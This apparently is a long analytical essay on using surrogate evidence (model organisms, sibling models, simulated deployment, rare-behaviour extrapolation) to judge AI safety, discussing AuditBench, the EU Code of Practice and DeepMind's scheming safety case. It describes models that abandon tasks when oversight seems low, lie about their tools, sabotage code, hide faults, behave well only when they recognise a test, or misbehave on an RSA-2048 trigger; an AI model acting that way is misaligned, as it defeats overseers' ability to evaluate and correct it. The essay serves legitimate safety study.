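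Chance in training is an unlikely explanation, because shuffling the order of the data changed the scores very little. However, the team tested this only on the cake beliefs, which the tools rarely detected anyway. The organisms may also differ in behaviour in ways that the matched rates miss. Two models might both favour Italian food in 12 per cent of replies, with one mentioning risotto in passing and the other praising it for a paragraph. In their summary of *The Model Organism Lottery*, the researchers say they suspect such differences. These would weaken the claim that the training method itself makes a fault easy or hard to find, but a developer still couldn't assume that a tool's score on one organism would hold for another with the same fault at the same rate.

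The study's models had about a billion weights and harmless faults, so the size of these differences may not carry over to frontier models. The tools also generally worked best when they could compare the organism with the model it came from. This may be more worrying for frontier models, because a developer who suspects that one picked up a fault during its main training may have no fault-free version to compare it with.

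### Damage that nobody intended

Training in a fault can also damage the rest of the model. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026), an informal report on two to three weeks of work, tested organisms from three published collections. Most still did well on a standard set of exam questions, but none came close to its original model on every test. They tended to follow instructions less reliably and to express less consistent preferences between outcomes.

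The clearest problem was in AuditBench, a collection of models with hidden faults that researchers use to compare auditing methods. Some of its models had learned their faults from invented documents about an AI system called PRISM-4. Asked to continue the words "Imagine a world", one of them began discussing the transparency of PRISM-4. Among 18,584 responses from AuditBench models based on Qwen, 15.2 per cent mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional developer. In a sample of these mentions, 41 per cent had nothing to do with the prompt, and about half of those also described the model's hidden fault as if it were an established fact. Together these figures imply that about

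$$0.152 \times 0.41 \times 0.5 \approx 0.03$$

of all responses gave the fault away for no reason. An auditor who simply read 100 such responses would have about a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. Ward lists AuditBench as a worst case, but a model that volunteers its secret is easier to audit than one that doesn't.

Readers disputed parts of this critique. Arcadia Alignment had found that one Qwen organism used its reasoning format correctly only 56 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for the original. Someone writing as an AuditBench author replied that the team had deliberately trained the Qwen models without reasoning, and that the main AuditBench results came from Llama models. Another reader thought most of the other evidence was weak, because a model trained to be poetic or to flatter people should be expected to follow precise instructions less well, and because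 predicting ordinary web text is a poor test of a chat model. On this view the organisms aren't broken, but their faults are more conspicuous than they should be in a test of auditing methods.

That seems a fair correction to the word "fried", but it leaves the problem of leaked training data unresolved. A group of independent researchers reported finding similar leaks in many other public organisms. Their method has an organism write many short texts, then picks out those to which the organism assigns a much higher probability than a trusted model does. They reported that an auditor using this method identified the fault in 73 per cent of AuditBench cases on average, more than with any other tool tested so far. They warn that success on these organisms could give auditors false confidence, because a future deceptive model probably wouldn't leak in this way.

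Arcadia Alignment distinguishes how strongly a model organism shows its fault from how realistic the organism is. A strong fault may be enough for testing a safeguard, but learning how a fault arises also requires realistic training. Realism can be hard to achieve even in a collection designed to be varied. In *Lessons from building a model organism testbed*, the organiser of a project on detecting deceptive models judged the project's organisms too simple for the results to apply even to current frontier models.

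### The extrapolator's circle

Medical researchers have argued about a similar problem for decades. *Evaluating animal models* credits a 1993 article by the philosophers Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks with introducing an influential distinction between hypothetical and causal analogue models. Researchers use an animal as a hypothetical model when it gives them ideas about people that they then test in people, and as a causal model when they test those ideas in the animal. LaFollette and Shanks accepted the first use but doubted the second, which requires that the animal and the human not differ in any way that matters to the cause being studied.

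Similar functions do not guarantee this. Pigs, rats and humans can all clear phenol, a toxic chemical, from the body, but they do it differently. Humans convert about 80 per cent of it by attaching sulphate, rats about 45 per cent, and pigs hardly any. Even rats and mice, which are closely related, gave the same result for only 70 per cent of the chemicals in one comparison of cancer tests. An AI model organism and its target may likewise both lie to a user for different internal reasons, so a method that detects one lie may miss the other. *Evaluating animal models* argues that the distinction between the two kinds of model is flawed and proposes one based on how scientists use animals in practice, but it accepts that extrapolation remains a worry.

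Checking that the animal and the human work in the same way leads to a difficulty that the philosopher Daniel Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* quotes the account in Steel's 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*. To know that the animal is a suitable model, researchers would already need to know how the cause works in humans, and then they wouldn't need the animal. Similarly, a developer who could establish that an organism's fault matches the target's would already know that the target had the fault and how it worked. The philosopher Emily Sullivan's term "link uncertainty" covers this kind of missing evidence.

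One way to avoid the circle is to assume that the surrogate and the target are alike until someone finds a difference. As Trott explains, Steel objects that this makes extrapolation easiest to justify when researchers know least, because they know of no differences. The objection has some force for frontier models, whose developers publish little about how they train them.

Steel's answer is comparative process tracing. Researchers work out the chain of causes in the model, then compare it with the target only at the stages where the two are likely to differ in ways that matter. *Models and mechanisms*, a paper that proposes the method, says any account of extrapolation must explain how researchers can justify a conclusion despite relevant differences between model and target, and how they can judge a model's suitability from limited information about the target.

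Steel's main example is aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould. It causes liver cancer in rats but had not been found to do so in mice. People exposed to it get cancer more often, but something else might explain the correlation, and a trial that poisoned people would be unethical. So researchers compared how the three species process the poison. The first phase was similar in all three, but in the second phase mice neutralised it very effectively, while rats and humans did not. Other evidence came from the damage it caused to DNA, including in human cells grown outside the body. The rat was therefore the better model, and nobody had to observe the whole path from poison to cancer in a person. Trott points out that researchers who compare human cells in a dish with rat cells in a living animal could mistake an effect of the dish for a difference between species.

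This method supports a limited conclusion. Russo (2009), in *Comparative process tracing*, a review of the book, sets out the theorem behind it. Suppose that the cause only ever promotes the effect in rats and never works against it. It then promotes the effect in humans as well, provided that the mechanism is intact in some of them. In a simple version, a fraction $p$ of the target population has the intact mechanism, the effect in that group is $e > 0$, and the effect in everyone else is zero. The average effect is then

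$$p \times e + (1-p) \times 0 = pe,$$

which is positive whenever $p$ is above zero. For a language model, one can think of $p$ as the fraction of situations in which the mechanism operates. The theorem would tell a developer that the fault sometimes occurs, but not whether it occurs once in ten uses or once in a million.

Russo adds that the theorem doesn't establish which mechanism the target has, and that clinical trials usually support conclusions about new patients without comparing mechanisms. In *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing*, first presented in 2008, Francesco Guala calls Steel's analysis the best so far but suggests that some extrapolation may not need process tracing. The circle remains a problem for other methods, though. In *Extrapolation of causal effects*, Khosrowi argues that some recent methods in economics need so much information about the target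 population that researchers could work out the effect from that information alone.

### Breaking the circle for one organism

Consider the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B model that stops partway through a list of tasks when its instructions suggest that oversight is low. A developer wants to know whether a much larger target might do the same. The organism might work like this:

1. The instructions suggest that nobody will check the work.
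2. The model's activations encode this.
3. That internal state makes the model more likely to stop.
4. The list stays unfinished.

Steel's method starts with the organism, so researchers would first need to confirm this chain by changing the activations at step 2 and checking whether the model stopped. They would then look for steps where the target is likely to differ. The target can read the same instructions, and a capable model probably encodes what they say about oversight. The third step is the most doubtful, because the organism learned to stop from examples written for that purpose, while the target would probably learn it only if training had rewarded work that merely looked finished.

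The developer can check the second step by giving the target many pairs of prompts that differ only in whether someone will inspect the work. A simple classifier trained on the target's activations should then distinguish the two kinds of prompt in newly worded examples, and do so better than a classifier trained on the activations of a copy with randomised weights. This check doesn't require the target to have the fault.

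For the third step, the developer can take the average difference between the two sets of activations and add it to the target's activations while it works through lists of tasks. If the target finishes fewer tasks than it does with a random change of the same size, the internal state probably affects whether it stops. Using the target's own activations avoids relying on a steering vector from a smaller model, which may not transfer. If the change has no effect, the organism is a poor guide to the target on those tasks, though the target might still stop early for some other reason. The developer can also search the training records for cases in which unfinished work earned full reward. Finding them would make the fault more plausible before anyone had seen it.

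Checking a detector requires a different comparison, because the detector may respond to traces of the organism's training rather than to the fault. Unlike a doctor, a developer can copy the target and give the copies the fault. Some copies should acquire it in a separate stage and others during ordinary training, with fault-free copies as controls. If the detector misses the fault in copies that acquired it during ordinary training, its success on the original organism is weak evidence that it will work on the target. If it finds the fault in every faulty copy and doesn't flag the controls, the developer can at least rule out the target's size and design as reasons for it to fail, though a fault that arose by accident might still leave different traces.

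The developer can run these checks without already knowing whether the target abandons its work in real use, so they avoid the circle as stated. But they can miss a difference between the surrogate and the target if the developer compares the wrong steps. Toxicologists knew from long experience that species often differ in how they process poisons. AI researchers have far less experience of how faults arise in training, so a developer could compare only the second step, find a perfect match, and still be wrong about the target.

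## Using surrogate evidence to approve a release

Comparing an organism with its target tells a developer about one fault. To approve a release, the developer has to judge many faults together and record why the evidence is good enough. Engineers in industries such as nuclear power do this in a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment" (a definition quoted in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). The safety case first appeared formally in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965, and some AI developers and regulators now want to use it. The application and environment matter for AI because a model that is safe as a writing assistant may not be safe with access to a company's servers.

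### Arguing from one model to the next

A developer that releases a new model every few months would like to reuse its earlier safety work. The argument goes like this:

1. Model A is safe enough for a certain use.
2. Model B resembles A in certain respects.
3. A's safety in that use depends only on those respects.
4. Therefore B is safe enough for the same use.

Here A is a surrogate for B, usually a sibling model. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists analogy as one of five kinds of reasoning that can connect claims, arguments and evidence in an AI safety case.

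The argument fails if nobody has established that A is safe. Lee, Zhu and colleagues point out that people often judge AI systems against human or automated systems that nobody has formally certified. Showing that B is no worse than such a baseline is useful, but it doesn't show that either is safe.

The third premise is the easiest to overlook. Two models with the same design and exam scores can still differ in whether they give in to a persistent user. In that case, the ways in which they are alike have little to do with the risk. Even a perfect resemblance is not enough if B will be used differently, for example with tools that A never had.

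Small differences can also add up when each approved model is the reference for the next. If every release raises some risk by 5 per cent, which is probably too little for a test to detect, the risk roughly doubles after 15 releases ($1.05^{15} \approx 2.08$).

### The European similarity test

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI contains an explicit version of this argument. The Code is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, the Code's safety chapter concerns only the few companies that provide the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed there would be 5 to 15 such companies.

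The chapter, whose English text is on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, calls model A a "safe reference model". A qualifies if it has completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received the report, or if it was on the market before the chapter came out. The developer must also have enough information about A and no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

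Model B then counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk, such as cyberattacks, if it passes three tests:

- The developer doesn't reasonably foresee "any materially different systemic risk scenario" for B.
- B's scores on quick benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk are all "lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" A's. The developer may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
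- There are "no known differences" in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

If B passes, the developer doesn't have to arrange independent outside tests of B for that risk or give outside evaluators free access to it after release. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, explains the clause using the example of a company that trains three models of different sizes, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, and releases them together. The company shows that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet.

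This argument uses evidence about a more capable model to draw conclusions about a less capable one, the reverse of the proposal for small public analogs. This is sensible for abilities. If Opus can't help someone build a weapon, a model that knows less chemistry probably can't either. The argument is less convincing for safeguards, because the same refusal training may work less well on a smaller model.

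The benchmark test also covers only capabilities. For propensities, meaning what a model tends to do, the developer only has to be unaware of any relevant difference between the two models, which is easier for a developer who has looked less carefully. Steel criticised a similar assumption in medical research, that a surrogate and its target are alike until someone finds a difference. The Code partly guards against this by requiring developers to add a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for missing information and measurement error.

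The Code also limits how far small differences can build up from one model to the next, because a model that relied on exemptions doesn't seem to have completed the full assessment that a new reference model needs. But the exception for older models means the first reference in a series may never have had such an assessment. If A loses its reference status because new evidence shows a problem, the developer has six months to find another reference or complete the parts of B's assessment that it skipped.

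There is still a good case for the rule, because qualified outside evaluators are scarce and it makes sense for them to spend their time on the most capable model in a family. The rule would be stronger if B also had to match A on quick tests of behaviour.

Google DeepMind has made the simpler assumption that if a model stays below an alert threshold for a dangerous capability, models developed before the next regular test will not reach the dangerous level. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) attributes this assumption to the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It holds only if the gap between the threshold and the dangerous level is larger than the progress made between tests. Barrett and colleagues worry that developers are deliberately improving some of the abilities in question. For example, a model that understands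 its own situation is a better product, but it may also be better at deceiving its overseers.

### When an approved model changes

The same argument is needed in reverse when someone fine-tunes a model that has already passed. The old assessment may not apply to the altered model, even though it has the same design and nearly all of the same training. Fine-tuning can change the behaviour that the assessment covered, even when the training data looks harmless, as it did in the experiments by Wang and colleagues. A benchmark of mathematics or chemistry would probably not reveal such a change.

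Lee, Zhu and colleagues note that many AI applications depend on another company's model, which that company can update without notice. The application's owner therefore can't assume that the system in use is still the one that passed. The researchers propose connecting the claims in a safety case to continuous tests and live measurements, so that a change in the model prompts a review of the claims that relied on the old version.

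### Replaying old conversations to a new model

Another approach is to run the new model itself and use a surrogate only for its future users. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, which OpenAI researchers call deployment simulation. They take a random sample of users' conversations with an earlier model and cut each one off just after a user's message. The new model writes the next reply. Another language model then checks the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and the rate of each kind is the forecast of its rate after release. An automated audit also looks for new kinds of misbehaviour.

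The study covered four models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) and about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, from hateful content to false claims that a task was finished. The conversations came from ChatGPT users who allowed OpenAI to use their data. The study excluded business customers and any conversation with an attached file, so its rates describe only part of the models' use.

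The forecasts varied in accuracy. The table shows five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, including the best and the worst, in incidents per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2's actual rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
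| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would become about three times as common. Its largest miss was calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would do this as often as GPT-5.2 did would have been wrong by a factor of only about three. OpenAI's own summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the launches studied.

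There are two possible causes of error. Let $r(X \to Y)$ be the rate of some misbehaviour when model $X$ answers conversations taken from users of model $Y$, and let $r(X)$ be the rate when $X$ is really in use. The ratio of the forecast to the truth is then

$$\frac{r(X \to Y)}{r(X)} = \frac{r(X \to Y)}{r(X \to X)} \times \frac{r(X \to X)}{r(X)}.$$

The first factor on the right is the effect of using old conversations in place of new ones, and the second is the effect of replaying conversations in an artificial setting instead of serving real users. After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues could measure both, and the artificial setting caused most of the largest errors. Without its effect, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main problem was a difference between the software that generated replies in the replay and the software used for ChatGPT,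 and they have since fixed that difference.

This suggests that past traffic was a fairly good surrogate for future traffic, at least between similar chat models released a few months apart. It might be a poor one after a major new feature, such as a new tool, because there would be no past conversations about that feature to replay.

### Was it better than simpler methods?

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with one of OpenAI's standard tests, which consists of prompts that had provoked misbehaviour in the past. This test covers nine of the categories, all of them kinds of forbidden content. When the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases and the standard test in 7. In three of its six misses, the standard test found no unsafe replies from either model, so it gave no direction.

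The difference is smaller when the comparison includes minor changes, with the simulation right in 20 of 27 cases and the standard test in 16. For GPT-5.4, the only launch with forecasts fixed in advance, both methods were right in 7 of 9 cases.

A harder baseline to beat is the assumption that nothing will change. The simulation came closer than this baseline in 11 of GPT-5.4's 20 categories, but it was no better on average by the score that the researchers had chosen beforehand. If a method predicts a rate $p$ and the misbehaviour appears in $K$ of $N$ replies, the score is

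$$-\frac{1}{N}\big[K \ln p + (N-K)\ln(1-p)\big],$$

where lower is better. Common kinds of misbehaviour dominate this score. The poor forecast for fabricated facts cost the simulation so much that leaving out this one category would have put the simulation ahead on average. The simulation did better where behaviour had changed substantially, coming closer than the baseline in 8 of 11 such categories. These are the cases a developer most wants to know about, but the developer can't tell beforehand which ones they will be.

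The researchers also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates (on a logarithmic scale) across three launches. Some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, so any method that identifies the common ones will get a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the assumption of no change.

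OpenAI describes its forecasts as pre-registered, meaning that the researchers filed them publicly before seeing the outcomes. They filed the first set on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release they improved the simulation and filed a new set on 20 April, one day before they first looked at the outcomes. The March forecasts had no statistically significant advantage over either the standard test or the assumption of no change. The April forecasts at first did clearly better than the standard test. The researchers then corrected an error that had made that test look worse than it was, and the advantage became much less certain ($p = 0.047$). They report all three stages and don't treat the final result as confirmation.

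### Whether the model can tell it is a test

The strongest result concerns whether a model can tell that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, the test results won't predict its behaviour in use. Williams and colleagues showed records of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each was a test. The copy classified 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of simulated ones as tests, compared with 98.9 to 100 per cent for standard tests, depending on the test. Many of the standard tests were recognisable by their format, such as an exam-style question.

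The simulation also seems able to reveal faults that nobody was looking for. Calculator hacking was new in GPT-5.1, and when the researchers later ran their audit on a simulation of that release, the audit detected it. This is only one example, and the fault was fairly common.

Agents are harder to simulate because their next step depends on files and services that keep changing, and running an unreleased agent on the live versions would be dangerous. Williams and colleagues therefore used a language model to simulate the responses of the agent's tools. They tested this on about 120,000 records of coding work that agents did for OpenAI staff. Another model was shown a real record and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. At first, it picked the simulated record only 11.6 per cent of the time. This rose to 49.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, when the tool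 simulator could consult the original record, the relevant code and past tool responses, and could read from network services.

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's conversations, so the team also tried 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, up from 1.75 with OpenAI's own conversations. That is surprisingly good for such old data. But the WildChat conversations came from ChatGPT users, so they might work less well for other companies' models.

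### Forecasting behaviour too rare to see

OpenAI doesn't expect the simulation to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Anthropic researchers had earlier tried to predict rarer behaviour by extrapolating from a small sample of the target's own behaviour.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, begin with the fact that a prompt can be dangerous even if the model has never answered it badly. A model might refuse 9,999 times and comply once. They therefore estimate the probability $p$ that each prompt produces the harmful behaviour, instead of recording whether one reply was harmful. Let $Q(n)$ be the probability that only the riskiest 1 in $n$ prompts reach. They assume that, for large $n$,

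$$-\ln Q(n) = k\,n^{-c},$$

where $k$ and $c$ are constants that they fit to the ten riskiest prompts in the sample. In other words, whenever $n$ grows tenfold, $-\ln Q(n)$ shrinks by the same factor.

Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 prompts each have a probability of at least $10^{-6}$ of producing a harmful reply, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have at least $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5. If it keeps shrinking by that factor, the probability will be at least about $10^{-2.67}$, or 1 in 460, for the riskiest 1 in 10,000 and about 1 in 60 for the riskiest 1 in 100,000. A developer who tested only 1,000 prompts and saw no harmful reply would still have reason to expect some after release.

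In the main test, Jones and colleagues used prompts asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, all of which are now old models. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, gives 86 per cent for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very inaccurate. The method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical method.

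In most of these tests, the researchers measured the probability of one specific harmful text or keyword, because that is quick to compute. But a model could give the same help in other words, which this measure would miss. The researchers also assume that the sample and the real prompts come from the same distribution, which doesn't hold if attackers learn from each failure and adjust their next attempt.

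OpenAI's simulation uses old conversations in place of new ones, and Anthropic's extrapolation uses a few hundred prompts in place of many thousands. Neither uses a different model to predict the target. The simulation is better for estimating how often ordinary users will meet a fault, including one nobody had thought of. Extrapolation can estimate the rates of rarer events, but the developer has to name the behaviour first and supply the right kind of prompts. Williams and colleagues suggest extending the simulation to rarer events by oversampling risky conversations and then correcting the estimate for the oversampling, much as active testing corrects for its choice of questions.

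### From test results to real use

Even results from testing the exact model may not hold in real use. Barrett and colleagues examined this problem in Google DeepMind's published safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that the model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. It reasoned that a model would need both basic awareness of its own situation and the ability to act as stealthily as the most skilled humans. DeepMind tested both abilities with specially designed tasks and concluded that the model didn't have both.

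The six reviewers assessed how well the tasks represented the abilities, how robust the poor results were, and how far those results applied to real use. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't reliably show the abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked them in deployment. Several stealth tests were not fully independent of one another, and nothing proved that the model hadn't deliberately underperformed. DeepMind also hadn't specified which tools, memory and other software the model would use when deployed. "Internal deployment" might have meant use by a few research teams or by a company of about 185,000 people.

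Another part of the case uses human employees as the surrogate. DeepMind argued that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from causing severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would need comparable skill to cause it. Barrett and colleagues consider this analogy intuitive but supported by little evidence. AI systems work faster than employees and may produce more than people can check, and many copies may make the same mistake at once.

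The reviewers also offer two counterexamples in which no one needed unusual stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital caused 45 minutes of erroneous trading that cost the firm more than $460 million. The Knight Capital loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion financial threshold for severe harm. Both events were also accidents, so neither shows that a saboteur would have escaped notice. But the CrowdStrike case does show that one bad change can pass ordinary checks and do enormous damage, and a scheming model might need to pass those checks only once.

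The review also has limits. The reviewers deliberately looked for reasons to reject the safety case, had little contact with DeepMind, and couldn't establish whether the company had used the case to approve the model or published it only as research. They judged it by the standards for a deployment decision, and by those standards their complaint about the missing description of the system seems hard to answer, since a safety case has to specify the use it covers.

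### One release decision

Suppose a company sells a chat assistant, A, that has passed a full assessment, and now wants to release B. B has the same design as A but has had further training in programming, and it can run commands on a customer's computer. The company has A's test results, results from a checkpoint saved three weeks before B's training ended, and a large sample of A's conversations. It also has several copies of B that it has trained to sabotage code.

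One claim is that B gives no more help with chemical weapons than A does. A's assessment could support this if B scores no higher than A on quick benchmarks of chemistry and general ability, and if the company knows of no relevant change in B's safeguards. If B scores clearly higher, the company needs to run the full set of weapons tests on B, including on a version without its safeguards.

Another claim is that in ordinary chat B will lie about its work in fewer than 100 of every 100,000 replies. The company can forecast this rate by replaying A's conversations to B. A forecast of 50 would give little assurance that the true rate is below 100, because five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were too low by more than a factor of two. A forecast of 20 would give more assurance, because only one of those forecasts, for calculator hacking, was too low by more than a factor of five. The Code lists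 the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" among the things that a safety margin should take into account, and comparing the margin with past errors is a simple way to do this. The company should use its own record of forecasts where it has one, because another company's simulation may have different errors.

The claim that B resists attempts to talk it into harmful behaviour needs tests of the final model, because the last three weeks of training, after the checkpoint, may have changed that resistance. The company can still save effort by starting with the attacks that worked on A and on the checkpoint. Any that works on B is direct evidence of a problem. If none does, testers still have to devise new attacks for B, and can then use the extrapolation method to estimate how B would respond to a much larger number of similar prompts.

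The altered copies of B may be the best evidence available that the company's monitoring software would notice sabotage. If the software catches them, that supports the claim that it would notice sabotage of that kind, but not the claim that B won't sabotage code.

A's conversations don't show how customers will use an agent that runs commands, so the company can't forecast the agent's behaviour by replaying them. It needs to test B in an isolated environment with simulated tools and the same instructions, memory and permissions B will have when customers use it. If those tests go well, the company can release the feature to a small group first and use their sessions as the sample for the next forecast.

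The Code requires a developer to report the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for release would no longer hold. For B, these might include any further fine-tuning, a new tool, or a measured rate of lying above 100 in 100,000. If one of these occurred, the company would have to repeat the affected tests, starting with those where it had relied on A.

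## Prediction as a test of understanding

Under the European Code, a developer provides evidence about its model. A regulator could also ask for evidence that the developer understands what it has built. Evan Hubinger (2023) proposed a standard of this kind in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* because he expected ordinary tests to fail on models that deceive their testers. Detecting deception in a finished model may require outwitting a very capable model that is trying to hide it, but preventing deception from arising in training doesn't necessarily require this.

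Hubinger wanted evaluators to judge whether developers know "what sort of model they got and why they got it". Evaluators would still run behavioural tests, and would require developers to show more understanding of more capable models. He thought this standard shouldn't favour any one research method, and that meeting it should take enough understanding to catch dangerous failures. But he didn't know how a developer could prove that it understood a model.

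Prediction is a natural candidate for a test of understanding, because whether a model will turn against its overseers is a question about its future behaviour, and anyone can check a forecast against what happens. Hubinger considered this test and rejected it for two separate reasons.

### Training a similar model and watching it

If he were free to predict a model in any way he liked, Hubinger wrote, "I could just train another similar model and see what it does", and this would add no understanding. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

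1. A developer can train a model similar to the target.
2. By watching the similar model, the developer can predict the target correctly.
3. Watching it teaches the developer nothing about why the target behaves as it does.
4. Therefore correct prediction doesn't show that the developer understands the target.

Whether a developer can train a similar model depends on how similar it has to be. Repeating a frontier model's full training could cost about as much as the original. Training a smaller model from the same family costs far less, as does training a surrogate that starts as a copy of the target's weights.

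In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026) built surrogates of this last kind for two open models that write out long reasoning before they answer, OLMo-3-7B-Think and Qwen3.5-2B. Each surrogate reads one record of the target's prompt, reasoning and answer, and returns numbers instead of text. One version predicts how likely the target is to give the same answer again. Another predicts how much removing each part of the prompt would reduce the chance of that answer. To get the correct values for training, the researchers ran the target ten times on each prompt and ten times on each shortened prompt. If the target gave an answer in nine of ten runs on the full prompt, but in none of the runs without a certain sentence, that sentence scored 1.

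The forecasters were more accurate than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 reading the same records, and used less than a ten-thousandth of the computation those models were estimated to use. The forecasters did well only when they started from the target's weights. Levy and colleagues present the method as a way to forecast a model's behaviour without explaining it. People usually want an explanation partly so that they can make such forecasts. The method is close to what Hubinger had in mind, except that the developer trains the copy to forecast instead of just watching it.

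### Polling other models

In *Measuring Predictability of Persona Evaluations* (2024), a project that Hubinger mentored, Thee Ho tested the premise that watching a similar model yields correct predictions. Ho asked nine models, all now old, whether they would say things like "It's important to be kind to others". Ho used the first 200 questions from each of nine sets, which covered traits such as agreeableness, appetite for risk and willingness to self-replicate.

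Ho first used each model's answers to predict the others'. The best match was between two sizes of one model, flan-t5-large and flan-t5-xl, with a correlation of 0.76, so one model's answers accounted for about 58 per cent of the variation in the other's. The Qwen models also best matched other Qwen models of similar size, but many pairs of models correlated only weakly.

Ho's other method didn't use a similar model at all. It stored the target's answers to some statements and looked up the ones closest in meaning to a new statement $x$. If $\ell(x_i)$ is the log probability of the target's answer to stored statement $x_i$, and $s_i$ measures how similar that statement is to $x$, the prediction from the $K$ closest statements is

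$$\hat{\ell}(x) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K} s_i\,\ell(x_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} s_i}.$$

For example, to guess whether a model would say that risk makes life more exciting, one looks up its answer on whether risks make life fun and interesting.

The method mostly worked better than polling other models. When Ho excluded stored statements with a similarity above 0.9, correlations that had been above 0.85 fell by about 0.02, while those that had been below 0.7 fell by about 0.10. Excluding everything above 0.8 lowered the correlations by about 0.20, but the method still beat polling for every model except Qwen1.5-14B-Chat.

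The look-up method did badly when Ho put "Hitler mode:" in front of each question but kept the stored answers to the ordinary versions. The average similarity of the closest stored question fell from about 0.9 to 0.7, which would have given a user some warning. Polling did better. All but one of the models tended to correlate more with the others with the prefix, probably because it pushed them towards similar extreme answers.

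Ho wanted to know whether predicting a model well requires a detailed understanding of how it works. It clearly doesn't for questions like these, because a table of answers to paraphrases is enough to make the predictions. But the predictions were only moderately accurate, and none concerned rare behaviour. Hubinger's premise is therefore true of some behaviours and some similar models, and a developer would have to check it for each new use.

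### What a developer can learn from a copy

Watching a similar model seems to teach the developer a little about why the target behaves as it does. Suppose the target lies about finishing its work, and a second model trained the same way but with a different random seed does too. This is some evidence that the cause is something the two training runs share, such as the data, rather than the seed. Levy and colleagues' forecaster also gives a little information about causes, because it estimates which parts of the prompt an answer depended on, though not how the model used them.

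A developer can learn much more by making the models differ on purpose. In a comment under his own post, Hubinger suggested that developers could demonstrate understanding by removing training data, without adding any, to fix a failure. They would have to know which examples had taught the model to fail. Someone pointed out that retraining a near-frontier model without those examples would be too expensive. Hubinger agreed, but thought researchers could probably find a good approximation.

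Taken literally, this test means training a second, similar model and seeing what it does, except that the developer chooses what to change and predicts the result. Hubinger's argument therefore works against a developer who trains one copy and only watches it, but not against one who uses copies for experiments. Philosophers disagree about how much more a developer would need in order to understand the target.

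The conclusion could also be read as saying either that correct prediction can't prove understanding or that it isn't good evidence of it. The first claim is true if there is even one way to predict a model without understanding it. But correct prediction might still be good evidence if the test makes that way hard to use. Schools still use exams, for example, even though students could copy from each other.

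### Cases that nobody can test

Hubinger's other argument is that even a developer who predicts a model well on every case that anyone can test might fail on the cases that matter. He illustrates this with RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two primes, which nobody had found when he wrote. Checking a proposed answer is easy, because it only requires multiplying the two primes together, but finding them is extremely hard. On a tiny scale, confirming that 97 × 103 = 9,991 takes a few seconds, and finding those factors given only 9,991 takes rather longer.

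A model could behave well on every input except those containing the two factors of RSA-2048. Nobody has found those factors, so testers could not write such an input even if they knew exactly what triggers the misbehaviour. A developer who always predicted good behaviour would be right every time until someone found the factors, perhaps years later, and the model received them and misbehaved.

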